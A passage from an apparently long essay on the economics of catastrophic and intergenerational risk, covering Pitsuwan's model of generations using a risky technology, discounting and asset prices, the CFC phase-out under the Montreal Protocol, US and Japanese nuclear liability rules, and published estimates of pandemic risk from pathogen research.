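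Jaeger, too, would like later generations to hold a right to a stable climate. At present anyone may pollute the atmosphere. A new law granting the right would face the same reluctant voters as a carbon tax, so he hopes that courts will find it in existing law. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to cut emissions, even though the danger was uncertain and lay in the future. But in *Juliana*, a suit by American children, a federal appeals court decided in 2020 that the question was not one for judges.

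### Generations that take turns with a risky technology

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a long line of generations that each decide whether to impose a risk on others, a decision Howard's later person never faces. Every generation lives for two periods, and only the young decide whether to use a risky technology. If they use it, they gain *s*. Nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, each use has a probability *λ* of causing a catastrophe in which everyone alive loses one unit. Pitsuwan assumes that *λ* is larger than *s*, so no one would use a technology they knew to be dangerous.

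If *p* is the probability that people currently give to its being dangerous, a generation's payoff is

(*s* − *pλ*)*a* − *δ*(1 − *pλa*)*p′λa′*

where *a* is 1 if the generation uses the technology and 0 if it doesn't. The symbols *a′* and *p′* stand for the next generation's choice and belief, and *δ* is the weight that people give to the next period. The first part is the gain from using the technology minus the expected harm. The second part is the harm that people expect in old age if the next generation uses it. A catastrophe proves that the technology is dangerous, and everyone then stops. Each safe use makes people more confident, and *p* falls to *p*(1 − *λ*)/(1 − *pλ*).

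In equilibrium, no generation can do better by changing only its own choice. Pitsuwan found that each generation then uses the technology whenever *p* is below some threshold, and that a range of thresholds can be equilibria. When the threshold is high, the young expect the next generation to use the technology anyway, so they may as well take the gain themselves. When it is low, they hold back because a safe trial would encourage the next generation to keep using the technology, and something could then go wrong in their old age.

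A planner who cares about every generation would count both the harm to the old and the value of what an early trial teaches later generations. The young ignore the harm, which makes them too reckless, and they ignore the value of the lessons, which makes them too cautious. With *s* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.5, Pitsuwan's formulas give the following thresholds.

| Weight on the next period (*δ*) | Temporary damage: equilibrium | Temporary damage: best | Permanent damage: equilibrium | Permanent damage: best |
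|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32–53% | 27% | 23–32% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 28–73% | 58% | 17–28% | 10% |
| 0.98 | 27–78% | 86% | 16–27% | 9% |

When the damage is temporary and people care little about the next period, they are too reckless in every equilibrium. At a weight of 0.9 on the next period, the best threshold is an equilibrium, but nothing ensures that people settle on it. At 0.98, people are too cautious in every equilibrium, because the planner values what a trial would teach so highly. When the damage is permanent, people are too reckless in every equilibrium in the table. For example, if they thought there was a 15 percent chance that the technology was dangerous, each of the three rows would contain an equilibrium in which they used it, but the planner would forbid it.

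In Pitsuwan's model, the young profit from the risk and the old only suffer from it, which is the reverse of the usual story about carbon. This assumption suits a new technology whose dangers appear quickly. Even the model's permanent catastrophe is milder than extinction, because later generations still exist to live with the damage.

### Why a farmer looks after his soil

Some people think markets already protect later generations through asset prices. A farmer about to retire could exhaust his soil in his last season, but he would then get less for the farm. The buyer cares about the soil partly because she expects to sell the farm herself one day. Broome describes the same chain of sales with a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that no one will fell for centuries. The forester can sell the growing trees before he dies, so he has a reason to plant what he thinks later owners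 will want.

This is an advantage of private ownership, since a politician near the end of his last term has no asset that he can sell for more if he plans well for the future. But the forester can't find out what timber people will want in 2300, so he has to guess what the next owner will expect the owner after that to pay. Broome concludes that such a market can be efficient only relative to what people now expect.

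The argument also works only when people own what they damage, as a farmer owns his soil. A coal company doesn't own the harvests that its emissions will ruin in 2150, so those losses won't lower its share price unless investors expect a tax or a lawsuit.

Even an owner who bears all of the damage has little reason to prevent it if it is far enough in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a farm that earns $100,000 a year forever is worth about $3.3 million. A farming method that will destroy the soil after 200 years lowers that value by only $9,000, so a farmer who can make an extra $10,000 from it today will use it. At 5 percent, the loss is about $116. At 1 percent, the farm is worth $10 million and the loss is nearly $1.4 million, so the farmer will protect the soil.

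People disagree about the right discount rate, and how we combine their views matters. If half of them discount at 1 percent a year and half at 5 percent, they count a harm 200 years away at about 7 percent of its size on average. Someone who used the average rate, 3 percent, would count it at 0.3 percent. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) applied this kind of averaging to the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In its main case, the average of people's own figures was six times as high as the figure for someone with average time preferences. A government could set its carbon tax by the higher figure, but the price of a farm depends on what buyers could earn by investing elsewhere.

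### What carries over to extinction

If humanity dies out, the farm and all other property will have no buyers. Every property owner therefore has some financial interest in humanity's survival, but it is small when the risk is small. If all the world's assets are worth, say, $500 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $500 million, shared among everyone who owns anything, but the firm in the worked example makes $3 billion from taking that chance.

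Debt is more promising. A government could borrow the $5 billion needed to compensate the firm and its customers, and the survivors would repay it. If humanity died out for some other reason, the debt would go unpaid, but no creditors would be left to bear the loss. Debt works less well when the catastrophe is two centuries away. At 3 percent interest, $5 billion grows to about $1.8 trillion in 200 years, far more than the $82 billion of expected harm that the deal would spare people alive at that time. At 1 percent, it grows to only about $37 billion, so the deal would leave them better off.

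Future people can't consent to paying, though, so we would be guessing that they'd want to, and they couldn't correct us. That may be a safe guess, since most people are glad to be alive. But on a strict person-affecting view, people who exist only because of the precaution gained nothing from it, so they would be paying for a benefit to others.

Compensation in the other direction, from us to later generations, fails more badly when the risk is extinction. We can make up for a hotter world, at least in part, by leaving people better machines and medicines, as Howard's earlier person does with her research. An agency for the future could therefore sell permission to emit a tonne of carbon at a price that left later generations no worse off. No price could do the same for a risk of extinction, because only people who lived after the danger had passed could collect the payment, and those who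 were never born because of the extinction would get nothing.

A change that was certain to cause extinction would fail Broome's standard, because people who never live consume no resources. But Broome compares only outcomes that are fully known, so his standard does not price a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

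## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a profitable product ended by treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began as a safety improvement. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont introduced CFCs, which don't burn and are far less toxic. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. But CFCs destroy ozone in the layer of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's damaging ultraviolet light, so the harm fell on everyone. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so gas that leaked from a refrigerator in 1970 could still be destroying ozone in 2070.

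### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are so stable that almost nothing destroys them until they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom that breaks up an ozone molecule soon becomes free to break up another, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

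DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the market in the late 1970s, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) records that the company had been paying for basic ozone research since 1972. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if their use threatened health, but the company would judge when the evidence was good enough. Until then, it and the rest of the industry opposed regulation, arguing that the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone was unproven. They had little to fear from the courts, because a woman with skin cancer couldn't show that CFCs had caused her tumour, let alone which company had made them.

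Some American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1975 S. C. Johnson, which makes household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants worked about as well, so shoppers needed only a little concern for others to switch. Self-interest doesn't explain their choice, because each can did almost no harm by itself. There was no similar boycott of refrigerators. The US government banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. World production of CFCs fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew.

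In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of its stations had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted such a loss. According to *The Refrigerator Revolution*, only this "ozone hole" made most people see the problem as a crisis. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole. Industrial countries agreed to halve their production of CFCs by 1999, and later revisions required them to end production by 1996.

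### What the United States counted

The Reagan administration disliked regulation, and its officials argued over the treaty partly in terms of costs and benefits. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a White House discussion paper, aimed for a policy whose benefits exceed its costs. It also warned, based on a risk assessment by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that inaction could be enormously costly.

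A government memo of 15 May 1987, now in the National Security Archive, gives figures based on that assessment. A freeze on production followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States, and a further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700. The memo values these lives at about $1.3 trillion for the first step and $106 billion for the second, in 1987 dollars. Industry had estimated that a freeze alone would cost the country about $1 billion. The cuts would cost more, but even if the first step had cost $100 billion, its benefits would have been 13 times its cost. The benefit figures exclude cataracts, non-fatal cancers and every benefit unrelated to health.

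Both steps work out to about $1.3 million per death prevented. The figure is this low partly because the officials applied a discount rate and many of the deaths were decades away.

The main count included Americans not yet born, as long as they were born by 2075, but left out foreigners who would get skin cancer. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) used the same cut-off, gave separate estimates for different birth groups, and followed some harms as far as 2165. The agency counted future people only as victims who would live and fall ill. It did not have to decide whether a life that never begins is a loss, because nobody expected thinner ozone to end humanity.

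Coase's question of which side can avoid the harm more cheaply also came up. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, favoured hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. These would have been cheap, but they would not have protected the crops and sea life that the EPA also considered, and many people would not have worn them every day for life.

### How the treaty limited production

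The treaty capped each member's production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country couldn't close its factories and buy the same amount abroad. The first limit froze CFCs at their 1986 level.

Each government could choose how to keep within its limits. The EPA compared several methods, including a fee on CFCs, an auction of the right to produce them, and bans on particular uses. In its rules, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), it chose quotas and gave them to firms free of charge, based on what each had produced or imported in 1986.

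Free quotas can make a limit profitable for the firms it restricts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a firm makes 100 tonnes of CFCs at a cost of $1,000 a tonne and sells them for $1,200 a tonne, for a profit of $20,000. If the limit halves everyone's output and buyers bid the price up to $2,000, the firm earns $50,000 from the remaining 50 tonnes. Newcomers can't undercut it because they have no quota. Congress took back part of this gain by taxing CFCs from 1990. A phase-out eventually ends the gain, but until then the high price gives customers a reason to buy substitutes that used to cost too much.

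Companies that bought CFCs also found ways to do without them. Some electronics makers found they could skip the cleaning step by changing how they soldered. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many industries gave up CFCs faster, more cheaply or with more environmental benefit than expected. Falkner (2005) argues that these industries mattered as much to the treaty's later success as the chemical companies did. Business helped turn the 1987 agreement, which only limited the chemicals, into one that eliminated them.

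### Trade restrictions on countries that stayed out

A country outside the treaty would have enjoyed the same ozone layer as the members without giving up CFCs. It could also have attracted the factories that members were closing. To prevent this, members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also agreed to ban imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

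These rules penalized free-riding. A country that exported refrigerators would lose its customers in every member state, and one that had no CFC factory would lose its supply. The penalty grew with each new member and would have been weak with only a few, so the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members had a selfish reason to impose the penalty, since it protected their own manufacturers from cheaper competition.

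Almost every country joined, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the money on offer. Taiwan provides some evidence that the trade rules mattered. It could not join, because most governments don't recognise it as a state, and it received no payments. It still kept to the limits, largely to avoid losing its export markets.

### Payments to poorer countries

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and caused little of the damage. Many of their households were about to buy a first refrigerator, which the treaty would make more expensive. The treaty gave these countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first, and their future production could have offset much of the reduction elsewhere.

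In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the Fund can pay for it, so the country benefits from a healthier ozone layer without bearing that cost. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. An executive committee manages the Fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to *Expanding the Watch* from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). At their 2026 meeting the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

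This is close to Coasean bargaining, because those who stood to be harmed paid others not to cause the harm. It was possible because governments did the bargaining. There were fewer than 200 of them, they already knew one another, and they could raise the money through taxes, so no individual could benefit while refusing to contribute.

### Why DuPont left the market

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied to senators who had asked the company to honour its 1975 promise. In his letter, which the Greenpeace campaign document *Du Pont* quotes at length, he stood by the promise but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would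 stop making CFCs.

The panel's scientific findings best explain the timing, because they were new, while the treaty and the substitutes had changed little between 4 and 24 March. Smith adds that the same senior managers were in charge throughout, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the change of policy either.

But DuPont could act on the science at a fairly low cost. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's money in the air*, put more weight on the company's economic interests, together with the ozone hole's political effect and the threat of US regulation, than on the science. CFCs were becoming less profitable. The patents on them had expired in the 1940s, so other firms could make them, and by 1988 they brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. International limits would give DuPont and a few other producers a chance to sell newer chemicals at a higher profit.

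Dialogue Earth goes further and writes that this opportunity existed solely because there were substitutes, but substitutes were profitable only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, but the new chemical cost more than CFCs and few customers would have chosen it. The company cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation came to look unlikely, and resumed it after the ozone hole made limits likely. It had applied for more than 20 patents around the time of the treaty, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a "billion-pound market" (presumably by weight).

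The decision still carried some risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, published the day after the announcement, reported the company's warning that buildings might need redesigning to let in breezes if no new refrigerant was ready in time. DuPont was willing to give up a profitable product before the law required it to, but only after regulation had changed what it stood to lose. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, asks why it didn't act in the early 1970s. A large part of the reason must be that DuPont would have lost customers to competitors if it had acted alone.

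### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that the treaty controls because they destroy ozone. The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates, and adds that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have come about a third of the way back down to their level before the hole. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). (NOAA is the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.)

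The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the least severe in over two decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around the Antarctic and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

The original treaty had two gaps. It exempted CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up as ingredients to make other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these leaks are slowing the recovery. The treaty also did not at first limit substitutes such as HFC-134a, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so DuPont's customers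 had replaced one external harm with another. Members did not agree to reduce these substitutes until 2016.

### Why this harm was easier to correct

Ozone loss was not an extinction risk in any of these official estimates. The EPA expected about a million extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, spread over many decades. But people would have survived to measure the damage, tighten the treaty and see the ozone layer recover.

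A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate and could check what they produced. Carbon dioxide is much harder to control because it comes from almost every part of the economy. The main substitutes for CFCs already existed in laboratories, and customers could switch without giving up refrigeration. Scientists could also measure the ozone loss and the chlorine that caused it, so they could settle the argument over DuPont's promise.

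Governments had 13 years between the hypothesis and the treaty, and even then they needed the ozone hole to persuade them. The hole was rather like a near miss, a smaller accident that reveals a failure capable of causing a catastrophe, and it appeared over a continent where almost nobody lives. It was lucky that CFCs contain chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had developed similar compounds with bromine, there would probably have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to expect it.

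## Nuclear power: insurance and liability with a ceiling

Unlike the victims of CFCs, people harmed by a serious reactor accident know which plant failed and who owns it. If the threat of lawsuits can make any company guard against a rare catastrophe, it should make a reactor owner do so. But since 1957 US law has limited what reactor owners would have to pay the public, and even without that limit no owner could pay for the worst accidents.

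### Why liability stops at a firm's assets

As with a Pigouvian tax, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes gains from any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets, because the firm loses the same amount whether the harm is two or a hundred times what it owns.

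Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company with $10 billion of assets runs a reactor whose worst accident would do $1,000 billion of harm. For $10 million a year, it could cut the yearly chance of that accident by 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year (0.00005 × $1,000 billion), five times its cost. But it would save the company only $0.5 million a year in expected liability (0.00005 × $10 billion), so the company won't take it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 billion of assets.

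In Shavell's notation, a firm with assets *y* spends *x* on care, and an accident causing a loss *l* then has probability *p*(*x*). Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*) × *l* is as small as possible. A firm that cares only about its average profit minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead, so it spends too little on care when *y* is much smaller than *l*.

The firm may also run a reactor that it ought to close. Suppose the precaution halves the chance of the accident from one in 10,000 a year, and the reactor earns $40 million a year. Even with the precaution, the expected harm is $50 million a year, so society would be better off without the reactor. The owner expects to pay only $1 million a year in damages, so he keeps it running and skips the $10 million precaution.

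These figures are for strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so the precaution would save the firm the whole $1 million instead of half. Shavell found that this makes the incentive to take care stronger under negligence, though here it is still far too weak. A careful firm would also pay nothing for accidents that happened despite its care, which gives it even less reason to close the reactor.

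Compulsory insurance can solve both problems in theory. A fair premium for full cover of this reactor would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. If the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution, the company will spend $10 million to save $50 million, and will then find that the reactor loses money. The company would never buy this policy voluntarily, because 99 percent of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

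Compulsory insurance may reduce safety if the insurer can't check how careful the utility is. Shavell's example is a utility that trains its reactor operators badly. Once the policy protects the utility's own assets, the utility has less reason to improve the training. The theory also assumes that some insurer could pay $1,000 billion, but no insurer could.

### The Price-Anderson Act

A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States, but they couldn't buy enough insurance. Insurers had few reactor customers, little premium income from them and no useful accident record, and a single disaster might have ruined an insurer. They pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover. Electricity companies and their suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux,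 Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for one nuclear accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 money. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million. In 1966 Congress removed the need for victims of a severe release of radiation to prove that anyone was at fault. They must still prove their injury or loss, its amount, and that the radiation caused it.

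In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with a second layer of cover, in which all the owners of large reactors share the cost of an accident at any one of them, paying only after it happens. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the two private layers totaled more than $560 million, which in effect ended the federal guarantee for large reactors.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

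| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of the 95 covered reactors, in equal shares per reactor | about $15.8 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

The ceiling is therefore about $16.3 billion. The second layer is $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5 percent surcharge. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the full sum would take almost seven years. In 2024 Congress extended the system by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

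Some accidents could cost more than the ceiling. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the estimates reactor owners made when applying to renew their licences. For the most extreme accidents considered, the estimated costs outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion.

Equal shares also weaken the incentive to prevent an accident. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) criticizes pooling for giving an operator no reason to consider the particular dangers of its own plant. The company that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than any other company. If it owned one reactor, its share would be $165.9 million, so the $10 million precaution in the example would save it only about $8,300 a year in expected liability, a sixtieth of what it would save if all its assets were at risk.

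But Legal Planet's complaint leaves out what an owner loses at its own plant. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 destroyed a reactor, and cleaning it up cost about $973 million. Insurers paid only $71 million for claims by the public, including legal costs. An owner that cared only about its own property would have had a strong reason to prevent the accident, but much less reason to spend money on containing the radiation once the reactor was beyond saving.

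### How large the subsidy is

A company whose liability has a ceiling doesn't have to insure against damage above it, and the money it saves is a subsidy even if no accident ever happens. The economist Anthony Heyes compares this to the government offering to pay for his car insurance, which would help him whether or not he crashed.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated what the missing insurance would cost. The premiums for the first $160 million of cover indicated what insurers expected to lose on smaller accidents, and the NRC had estimated the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to both, which gave a probability for losses of every size, and used it to calculate the average yearly loss above the ceiling. By their estimate, the subsidy was $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982. It fell to $22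 million after 1988, when Congress raised the ceiling to about $7 billion.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, kept Dubin and Rothwell's method but found that the earlier study had misread the insurance contracts. They concluded that this mistake had inflated the subsidy estimate by a factor of four to ten. Correcting it would reduce the $22 million to between $2 million and $6 million.

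Even the lower figures look too high given their inputs. The NRC's worst case was an accident causing $10 billion of damage, with a chance of 8 in 10 million per reactor each year. With a ceiling of $7 billion, that accident would leave $3 billion uncovered. For the subsidy to be worth $22 million, an accident that bad would have to happen at least once every 140 reactor-years, which is more than once every two years in a country with 100 reactors. Even a $2 million subsidy would require one about every 15 years in that country. No US accident has used up even the first layer of insurance.

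A worst case of $10 billion now looks far too small. An accident that did $200 billion of damage would leave about $184 billion above today's ceiling. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the ceiling is worth $184,000 a year to the reactor's owner. If the chance is one in 10,000, the ceiling is worth about $18 million. Two very large disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have occurred in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which fits the higher probability, but those plants differed from most American ones.

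In the magazine Regulation (2002), Heyes called both published estimates, including his own, "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster and has set the premium to match, but Heyes thinks nobody does.

### Fukushima: liability without a ceiling

Japanese law set no limit on what a reactor's owner must pay for an accident. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors released radioactive material. The law had required only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) of cover for the plant. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have passed $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, which probably includes the clean-up.

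TEPCO couldn't pay such sums. It supplied Tokyo's electricity, and if the government had let it go bankrupt, evacuees would have had to compete with its lenders for what was left. So the government set up a fund that gives the company money for compensation, and in 2012 it took a majority stake for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay the fund over decades, partly from what they charge for electricity. The state advanced most of the money, but much of the cost falls on electricity customers, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

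TEPCO's shares lost about nine-tenths of their value, so unlimited liability put almost everything the owners had in the company at risk, but it didn't make the company careful enough. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, and its managers put off building defences and asked for more study. The judgment-proof problem may not explain this decision, since TEPCO had far more to lose than the defences would have cost. The managers may have doubted the estimate, and a larger penalty does little to correct that kind of mistake.

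The Congressional Research Service calculates a liability ceiling of $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site. Congress would have to decide who paid the damages above that amount, much as the Japanese government did.

### What victims get from the ceiling

Supporters of Price-Anderson point out that victims might receive less without it. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, from the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reports that Geoffrey Rothwell, who helped make the first estimate of the subsidy, later defended the Act on these grounds. Without the Act, victims could collect only the owner's insurance and whatever the company was worth. The $10 billion company in the example would run out of money well before the present system did. Whipple and Okrent (1978) examined the same kind of limit in other large technologies, where the possible harm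 also exceeds the insurance and assets available to victims.

I find this a good argument for pooling, but it doesn't justify letting the company that caused the accident keep the rest of its assets. Congress could keep the guaranteed fund and also make that company pay until it had nothing left.

Victims also get paid sooner. The American Nuclear Society defends the Act partly because it makes money readily available and brings all claims before a single federal court. At Three Mile Island, insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, adjusters advanced living expenses to the families. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families. But the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003, and about $29 million of the $71 million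 went to expenses rather than compensation.

Another possible advantage is that insurers can inspect plants for safety. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability policies for US reactors and sends engineers to the plants, so it doesn't depend on the owners' accounts of their own safety. The engineers may notice problems that the owner and the government have missed.

Premium discounts do little to encourage safer operation, though, because the average premium for a whole site was only about $1.5 million in 2025. Even free insurance wouldn't persuade an owner to spend $10 million a year on a precaution. The pool has more influence when it threatens to withdraw cover, because a reactor can't legally run without it.

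The pool's financial interest in safety is limited too. It can lose at most $500 million in one accident, so the $10 million precaution would save it about $25,000 a year. The pool has a reason to prevent accidents, but it loses the same amount whether one does $1 billion of harm or $1,000 billion. The same would be true of an insurer that covered pathogen research up to a fixed sum.

### Why reactors also need licences

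The NRC can require the $10 million precaution as a condition of the licence, even though neither the owner nor its insurer would gain from it. Shavell recommends direct regulation for firms that couldn't pay for the harm they might do, but only if the regulator knows which precautions are worth taking. Heyes similarly argues that because the Price-Anderson Act shields owners from most of the cost of a disaster, the NRC has to stop them from skimping on safety, but he is sceptical that regulators do this well.

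A regulator can also penalise a company before anyone gets hurt. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. The NRC fined the owner more than $5 million, but the owner reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and on buying electricity while the plant was shut. A company can pay costs like these, so the threat of a shutdown can influence its behaviour even when a full accident would cause far more harm than it could pay for.

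But a licence doesn't make the owner pay for the harm that remains. In the example, the reactor earns $30 million a year after paying for the precaution and still does $50 million of expected harm. A tax of $50 million a year would exceed its profit and close it. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what replaced it. If the replacement were a coal plant whose owner paid nothing for its smoke and carbon dioxide, people might be worse off. Heyes considers this general type of argument, in which one distortion offsets another, and thinks it is hard to make for nuclear power. Unpriced carbon emissions seem the best candidate for the offsetting distortion.

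*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American free-market think tank AIER, proposes repealing Price-Anderson, removing the NRC from civilian nuclear power, and leaving safety and insurance to private companies. Repeal would put more of each owner's money at risk. But the $10 million precaution would still be worth only $0.5 million to a company with $10 billion, and no regulator would require it.

US policy is moving towards new kinds of reactor rather than towards repeal. In March 2026 the NRC announced a separate set of licensing rules for advanced designs. Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, describe it as the first rewrite in three decades. New reactors below 100 megawatts will have much less private cover, because they stay outside the shared second layer and their owners need at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government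 would pay for damage above that, up to the original limit of $560 million.

### When nobody is left to sue

No reactor accident in these estimates comes close to ending humanity. If a product did cause human extinction, no claimant, court or insurer would remain, so a firm would expect to pay no damages for it, however large its assets. The owners would still have some reason to be careful, because they would lose their company and their lives, but liability law would not add to that reason.

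If firms had to insure against human extinction, an insurer could promise to pay $82 quadrillion, knowing that nobody would be left to claim it. Competition would push the premium down to little more than the cost of the paperwork, and insurers would gain nothing by inspecting the firm. Requiring the firm to hold enough assets to pay for the harm would be equally useless.

Liability could still help indirectly if the precautions against extinction also prevented smaller accidents whose survivors could sue. Otherwise the firm has to bear the cost before an AI catastrophe, through licence conditions, a tax on the risk or mandatory payments.

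## Pathogen research and synthetic DNA: charging for a small chance of a pandemic

Some virologists make influenza viruses more transmissible in the laboratory to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. This is the most disputed kind of "gain-of-function" research. Many more scientists order custom DNA from companies, nearly always for harmless work such as developing drugs, but someone could also order a dangerous pathogen's DNA. The people who do the research or buy the DNA gain from it, while everyone else bears a small chance of a pandemic. Even the worst pandemic in the published estimates would leave most of humanity alive, so victims could still sue, but no university or DNA company could pay the damages.

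Governments fund most of the pathogen research through grants, whereas companies sell synthetic DNA for profit. A grant-funded laboratory has no customers to lose to a cheaper and less careful rival. Its scientists gain publications and advance their careers, while the public gets most of any benefit from the work. A tax on the research would come largely out of the government's own grants, and a government can refuse to fund a project it wants to stop. A DNA company that pays for precautions, however, may lose customers to one that doesn't.

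### Expected deaths from a year's work in one laboratory

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) strongly supported most work on dangerous pathogens and thought scientists could do almost all of it with little or no risk of an epidemic. They objected to research that aims to create new viruses that could cause a pandemic, and estimated how many deaths to expect from it.

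They began with accidents reported to the US government from 2004 to 2010. Four workers caught infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level. The table shows this rate multiplied by their other factors.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
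| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

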